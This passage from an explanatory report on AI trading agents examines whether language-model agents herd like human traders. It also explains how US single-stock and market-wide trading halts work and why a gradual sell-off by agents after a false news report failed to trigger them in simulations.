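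Economists often reserve "herding" for traders who ignore their own information and copy others. AI agents may do this less than people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment, first run on financial professionals, in which models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Chains of copied decisions accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' choices and about 20% of the professionals'. Models explicitly told to maximise profit began to copy when it was profitable, but they missed most of those opportunities.

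These findings are consistent with the Opus agents' simultaneous purchases, because agents can make the same trade without copying each other. How common this is among customers' agents is unknown. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to agents in live markets.

### Trading halts

Exchanges can stop trading when prices move too far. *Agentic Trading* (2026) explains that a halt gives information time to spread and may prevent panic selling. After a false report, a halt gives the company time to issue a denial and other traders time to read the denial.

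For large US stocks, the single-share rule sets a band 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A sudden drop from $100 to $94 would hit the lower edge at $95. But if the price slides steadily to $94 over four minutes, the average falls to about $97.60 and the lower edge to about $92.70, so the price never reaches that edge.

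This is why the rule failed in the simulated market. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the false report triggered no pause in any of 300 runs. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2%. The rule did help in the crash that began elsewhere, where it paused trading twice per run and reduced the deepest fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

The market-wide rule has a much higher trigger. It stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, with further halts at 13% and 20%. The AP tweet pushed the index down by about 0.9%, but the market had been rising that day, so the index's lowest point was about level with the previous close.

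A market-wide trigger low enough to have halted trading after the AP tweet would also halt it on many ordinary days, and would prevent people from selling after real disasters as well as invented ones. A freeze in the broker's own software can stop AI agents while other customers keep trading. But the owners of those agents can't sell for ten minutes, even if the factory really is on fire.
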